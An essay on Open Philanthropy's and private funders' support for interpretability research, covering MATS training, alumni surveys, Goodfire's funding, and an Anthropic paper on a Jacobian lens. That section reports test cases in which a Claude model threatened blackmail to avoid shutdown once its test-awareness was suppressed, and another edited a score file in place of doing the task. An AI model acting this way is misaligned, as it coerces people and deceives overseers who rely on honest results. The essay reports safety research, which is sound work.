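Open Philanthropy began funding this kind of training before its first call for interpretability research. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS. According to Coefficient Giving, the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

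The funder's opinions can affect what MATS teaches even if its grants don't specify a subject. Rocket and colleagues explain that cohort size depends on how much money MATS raises, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS was short of money and couldn't admit as many people as the mentors wanted. Shortages like this give MATS a reason to choose mentors whose work its funders like.

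Open Philanthropy also funded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches the machine learning engineering that technical safety jobs require. It gave ARENA £245,895, or about $318,000, in July 2024 (Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*). A later Longterm Wiki entry lists a grant of £845,790, or about $1.04 million, in January 2025. Both grants came from the budget for building up the field. Their descriptions don't mention interpretability, so they are evidence of support for technical training in general.

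The $30,000 online course was explicitly about mechanistic interpretability. Open Philanthropy had invited applications to develop courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking, and chose Sincxpress Education to make this one for the teaching site Udemy, along with free YouTube videos (Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education*). People who would never get into MATS can take a course like this, though they have to find it and finish it to benefit.

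### Why beginners choose it

In Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, Olah described the study of new circuits as having low research risk. Someone who examines an unstudied part of a network will probably find something to report, even if it's minor. The low risk matters to a person with three months to produce a first result.

Interpretability research can also be done on inexpensive equipment. GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, the models studied in two of the best-known circuit papers, are small enough for one person to study without a company's computers. SPAR's 2026 project list still included one on single-layer networks. Nanda wrote in the comments on the MATS retrospective that research on overseeing advanced AI, by contrast, generally needs a lot of computing power and access to the leading models.

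Beginners don't have to invent a question either, since experienced researchers have published exercises and lists of open problems, such as Apollo Research's.

Nanda's mentoring is another reason. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a month of remote training and brought ten of them into the main programme. If 44% of the 63 fellows worked on interpretability, he supervised more than a third of those roughly 28 people. In summer 2025 he supervised four of the 11 interpretability posters.

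Applicants for Nanda's following round had to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. Nanda said in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that about 32 people would then get five weeks of paid online training, and about eight of them would go on to 12 weeks of research with him. The other 24 or so learn some interpretability without joining the main programme, so the main programme's figures understate how many people start in the subject.

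Pay makes any of these routes more practical. In winter 2023–24, a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, offered MATS fellows $4,800 a month, while MATS covered housing, office space and computing.

### Did the programmes train too many?

MATS worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally shift the whole field towards that style. Rocket and colleagues compared a cohort of about 60 fellows with roughly 500 technical researchers in all of AI safety. On those numbers, the 28 interpretability fellows from a single winter amounted to more than 5% of the field.

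A commenter who worked in AI policy argued that MATS gave interpretability too much weight and governance too little. Kidd replied that the constraint was the supply of mentors. MATS had approached 25 people in governance and related policy work before its next two cohorts, and seven more governance researchers had expressed interest. Interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors. The critic answered that MATS selects the mentors and fellows, so it can't treat their interests as outside its control. This is a fair point, and MATS did later change the mix, but a programme can't teach a subject if too few people are willing to mentor in it.

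Nanda defended the fellows' wish to work at AI companies. For interpretability, he thought Anthropic was clearly a fantastic option and Google DeepMind, his own employer, a decent one, though he acknowledged his bias. He also named OpenAI, Apollo and academic laboratories. His list shows that jobs existed in 2024, but not that there were enough for everyone the programmes trained. Apollo's interpretability team began to shrink later that year.

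Another reply is that interpretability skills transfer to other work. Redwood's researchers moved from circuits to control, and Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau went from interpretability research to grantmaking. The MATS projects have also changed. In summer 2025, participants in the interpretability track worked on suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, recovering secrets from models, and finding the sentences that matter most in a model's written reasoning. Few of the posters were about tracing circuits, so people who entered through interpretability that year were often learning methods that are also useful for evaluations and control.

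I think this reply shows that the training wasn't wasted, but not that interpretability was the best field to train in. A fellow who spends three months on control also learns to run experiments on language models. If safety organisations mostly need people for control and evaluations, fellows who trained in those areas wouldn't have to switch fields.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his loss of confidence in full understanding was no reason to "massively scale down our investment". The host estimated that the field had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. Even if Nanda is right, MATS could reasonably reduce interpretability's share of new fellows, because keeping that many people employed is a separate decision from training more of them at the same rate.

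### Where the alumni went

In his 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that, according to MATS, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He linked to a social media post by Kidd and gave no sample size, response rate or definition of safety work. MATS's more detailed surveys support a high figure, but not this exact one.

MATS (2024) surveyed people from its first four cohorts and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing alignment research independently. The survey results don't show how many of the independent researchers had funding.

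The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked in the field. The true share could therefore range from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the survey's 78% is more likely too high than too low.

One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. In a correction, MATS (2024) described three such alumni, two of whom had first answered too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described their work there as "alignment and pretraining", and the third was working on safety-related start-ups. The line between safety and capabilities work therefore depends partly on how people describe their jobs.

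A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) warned that the respondents were self-selected and probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. They made up less than a third of those who had completed the programme, since the cohorts of known size total about 400 people.

This survey's published results also conflict. The written summary gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort. But the table of cohorts, which covers 106 of the respondents, implies that 95% worked at such organisations and 81% at leading AI companies. People on a company's safety team could count in both categories, but the table lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe. Until MATS explains how it classified employers, readers can't use the table to confirm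 the figure in the letter.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure what MATS achieved, because some fellows would have gone into safety research anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections. These benefits could bring new people into safety research, but they could also help people already committed to it get better jobs.

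None of these surveys reports results by research area. To show whether the programmes trained too many interpretability researchers, MATS would have to publish how many of its interpretability fellows found paid safety work, how long it took them, and whether they stayed in interpretability, along with the same figures for its control and evaluations fellows.

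## Did philanthropy still matter once companies and investors were paying?

Companies were paying for interpretability before Open Philanthropy was. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI, and when he, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they made it central to the company's direction. By 2026, investors had put more than $200 million into a single interpretability start-up. Open Philanthropy's grants could still have made a difference, but only by paying for things that companies wouldn't have paid for as soon, or at all.

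### The private money

Goodfire is a start-up that sells tools for understanding and editing AI models. Less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million from investors including Menlo Ventures and Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy runs the interpretability pilot on deception, was one of the investors. Bloomberg's Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put the company's total funding at $209 million, about 26 times the $8.1 million in named interpretability grants and 15 times the broad total of $13.8 million.

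AI companies don't publish what they spend on interpretability, but author lists give a rough idea of the size of their teams. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on circuit tracing, has 27 authors, all at the company. If each cost Anthropic $500,000 a year in pay and computing, together they would cost $13.5 million a year, nearly as much as the broad total for Open Philanthropy's grants since 2021. The $500,000 is a guess, and some of the 27 probably spent only part of their time on interpretability.

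At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda's team trained and released Gemma Scope. The size of OpenAI's current effort is the hardest to estimate. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that both rivals had "some interpretability efforts", and he urged them to spend more. Safety research is still not a large part of what AI companies do. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

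### Why the totals are a poor comparison

Investors buy shares and expect a product, so Goodfire spends its money on more than research. Mark Bissell of Goodfire said in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the company had more than 40 people doing a mix of research, engineering and product work. One customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, uses Goodfire's methods to spot personal data before it reaches outside providers. The $1.25 billion is an estimate of the company's worth, not money spent on interpretability.

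The comparison with Anthropic and Google DeepMind is misleading for a different reason. A researcher at Anthropic draws a salary and uses the company's models and computers, so she doesn't need a grant. As companies hire more of the interpretability researchers, fewer need grants, which may partly explain Open Philanthropy's low total.

A grant matters to the extent that it changes what happens. A $70,000 grant for a test no company wants to run could achieve more than another $70,000 in a company's budget, but it could also achieve nothing if the recipient would have done the same work without it. Grants could have made a difference by funding ideas before companies took them up, training people whom companies later hired, keeping tools public, or paying for independent tests of companies' claims.

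### Did grants pay for ideas before companies did?

The field as a whole did not need Open Philanthropy's grants to get started. Open Philanthropy announced its first interpretability awards in April 2022. Amodei dates the early work on image models to 2014–2020, and by 2021 Anthropic had worked out some of the basic mathematics for language models. According to an Anthropic job notice, the team's research came from ideas its members had before they joined, including the original work on circuits.

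Whether philanthropy mattered is harder to judge for sparse autoencoders. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees and Anthropic published work on them at about the same time, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic found the method "in parallel with others". If nobody had funded the independent researchers, the field would probably have had sparse autoencoders just as soon. The independent paper may still have persuaded some people that the result was real, because a second group had found it in different models.

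The best example of philanthropy funding research before companies did is work on decomposing a network's weights. Apollo Research developed a method for this while Open Philanthropy was paying for much of its work, and Goodfire took over the research when it hired Lee Sharkey. How much credit the grants deserve depends on whether the method proves useful on large models.

Early funding can also look more important than it was. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on steering language models by adding to their activations into academic papers, with the help of outside writers. Zhang and colleagues report that the main research was already finished and written up online. Zhang also worried that better steering could make AI more profitable and speed up its development, although he guessed that the fund had made the right decision.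 If he was right to worry, a company's adoption of a grant-funded idea could do harm as well as good.

### From a grant to a company payroll

Sam Marks's career is the easiest to trace. He attended MATS in summer 2022, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, and received his PhD from Harvard in May 2023 for work in pure mathematics, according to his own page, *Samuel Marks*. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended the grant for his postdoctoral position in David Bau's lab, where he co-led the paper on sparse feature circuits.

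Marks now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, the team aims to judge AI systems by whether the processes behind their behaviour look suspicious, not just by the behaviour itself. The team uses white-box and black-box methods. In October 2025 Marks announced Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can use (Marks, *Sam Marks*).

He might have ended up at Anthropic anyway. He was interested in AI safety at least a year before the grant, and Bau had other funders who might have paid for the position. But the postdoc gave him, a mathematician, time to lead a substantial paper in a new field, which must have made him easier to hire. Open Philanthropy later lowered the grant's recorded amount. An early departure for Anthropic would explain the reduction, but Open Philanthropy hasn't given a reason.

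Zhang believes that Anthropic hired some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees. It hired at least one, Hoagy Cunningham, since Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists him as an author. Alex Tamkin, who held an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his PhD at Stanford, is now a research scientist at Anthropic, according to FAR.AI's page *Alex Tamkin*.

Such moves are common enough to appear in papers' footnotes. The list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others from Apollo, EleutherAI, FAR.AI, Leap Labs and Harvard, five organizations that have all received Open Philanthropy money. One of its footnotes reads "Work done prior to joining Anthropic."

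These examples are easy to find because the people in them succeeded and kept publishing. Nobody has published a list of interpretability grantees who left the field, so we can't infer from three known moves to Anthropic how often a grant leads to a safety career.

### Small grants for public tools

Tools cost much less to fund than researchers. Manifund lists $13,000 in bridge funding for TransformerLens, the library for experimenting on small models, and $6,800 for SAELens and other projects by the group Decode Research. Bridge funding covers a gap between other sources of money, so the $13,000 may have kept a widely used library maintained or only saved a later funder the expense.

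Anthropic has since worked with some of the same people. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the release in collaboration with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosts the graphs. Neuronpedia had made its code public two months earlier (Lin 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Anthropic could have built a website itself, but it would have had less reason to support its competitors' models.

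Philanthropy played a smaller part in providing open models. EleutherAI made Pythia, the model used in the SHIFT experiment, but Open Philanthropy's interpretability grant to EleutherAI paid for Nora Belrose's research. Most of the larger models that outsiders study come from companies, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The US government helped pay for NDIF, which hosts the largest of these models.

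### Reading unspoken words at Anthropic

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) described a way to read words that a model is ready to say but hasn't said. Liang (2026), in slides with the same title, lists 16 authors, all at Anthropic.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a model's activations, *h*, at one layer. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in *h* would change the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. The lens then gives every word fragment in the model's vocabulary a score:

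scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

Here *W* is the model's table for turning final activations into words, and "norm" rescales the numbers. Suppose that, after the averaging, each unit of one neuron's activation raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, and each unit of another neuron's activation lowers it by 0.2. If their activations are 2 and 1, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, ignoring the rescaling. The averaging removes effects specific to one context, leaving the words the activations tend to make the model say in general.

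Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

They also took a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The patterns that the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model could still write fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

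The paper also revisits a test in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without modification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers turned off the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values.

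Outsiders, including university researchers with grants, couldn't have run these experiments, which required the weights of Anthropic's own models. But the author list suggests that the work drew somewhat on research outside the company. It includes Subhash Kantamneni, who led the tests that found little benefit from sparse autoencoder probes, and a Rowan Wang, presumably the researcher who found the circuit for names at Redwood when Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

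### Who tests what a company claims?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the July paper and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's response is the most useful technical check. He repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and was persuaded that models store intermediate results the way the paper describes.

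Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for some of the results. If a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, replacing "France" might work only because it shifts a general notion of Frenchness that "France" and "Paris" share. In that case, replacing "Paris" at the same layer should work about as well. In Anthropic's model, replacing "France" worked much better, which counts against this explanation. But on Qwen, Nanda found some prompts where the two replacements worked about equally well. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what an auditor should investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

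Nanda works for a rival company, so this check needed no philanthropic money. The other commentators were two French neuroscientists and four researchers from the nonprofits Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities. Anthropic chose them all, and when the neuroscientists suggested further tests, its own staff ran them. An outsider who doubts a result about Claude still has to either ask Anthropic to look again or test a different model.

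Open Philanthropy helped fund a more independent check, AxBench, which found that simple prompting beat sparse autoencoders at steering. Two months later, Google DeepMind's team cited other groups' negative steering results as one reason for giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Nobody has said how much AxBench contributed to that decision, but this is the best sign that a grant-supported test affected what a company did. Companies do sometimes criticise their own methods. DeepMind published its disappointing results, and Goodfire's staff discussed on the Latent Space podcast why simple probes can beat sparse autoencoders.

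Outside testing matters more when a company makes claims to investors. Goodfire says in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations and to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Both claims may well be true, but Goodfire has an obvious interest in presenting them favourably. A university laboratory has nothing to sell and could test them if it had the models and data.

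Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission on US government policy, complained that American companies block the access that interpretability requires. It asked the government to fund NDIF and provide computers for this research. More grants to outside researchers won't solve the problem if companies don't let them study the models.

### The case that companies would have done it anyway

Most of the best-known results in interpretability would still exist without any of the named grants. Company researchers produced the early circuits work, Golden Gate Claude, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens. Their companies had the models, the computing power and a commercial motive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries where customers will pay for explanations. Investors then gave Goodfire far more money than Open Philanthropy ever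 gave the whole field.

On this view, the grants may even have subsidised Anthropic's recruitment. Donors paid for Marks's training at MATS and in Bau's laboratory, and Anthropic gained an experienced team leader. Anthropic could have afforded to train him itself, and its fellowship programme suggests that it is willing to pay for such training. Open Philanthropy also chooses causes partly because they attract little money, which is a reason to leave interpretability to the companies and fund something the companies neglect.

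This argument is convincing about the leading results but weaker about training, because a company that trains a beginner may lose her to a competitor and so has a reason to let someone else pay. A subsidy to Anthropic may also be worthwhile to a donor who cares only about safety, if Marks does more to make AI safe there than he would have done at a university. Training people for control or evaluations might still have achieved more.

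But hiring also weakens outside testing. Kantamneni helped show the limits of sparse autoencoders as an outsider and now publishes as an Anthropic employee. He may be just as rigorous there, but the field has one fewer person who can test Anthropic's claims independently. If a grant is meant to create independent critics, it partly fails when a company hires the grantee.

### How to estimate what the grants changed

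A fair estimate would compare people who got grants with similar people who didn't. The Long-Term Future Fund has the records to attempt this. In the 11 months to March 2024, it accepted 159 of the 672 applications that it didn't immediately reject, or 23.7%. Its standard changed with the money available, so two equally good applicants could have received different answers by applying a few months apart. The standard was strictest around September 2023 and later returned to roughly its early 2023 level.

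Suppose the fund supported 20 people just above its standard for $40,000 each and rejected 20 just below it. If 12 of the funded people and 9 of the rejected ones later worked in AI safety, the grants would account for about three of the 12 careers. At a total cost of $800,000, that is about $267,000 for each additional researcher. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also understate the value of funding if some of the rejected applicants got money elsewhere.

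Counting careers wouldn't be enough, because a researcher who joins a company might have done more good outside it. The study would also have to estimate how much later each important result would have appeared without the grant. The delay might be a few weeks for sparse autoencoders and much longer for a test that no company wanted to run. Recipients could help by saying what other offers they had when they accepted the money. Only the funders have the names of the people they rejected, so they would have to run the study themselves or share their records with someone who could.
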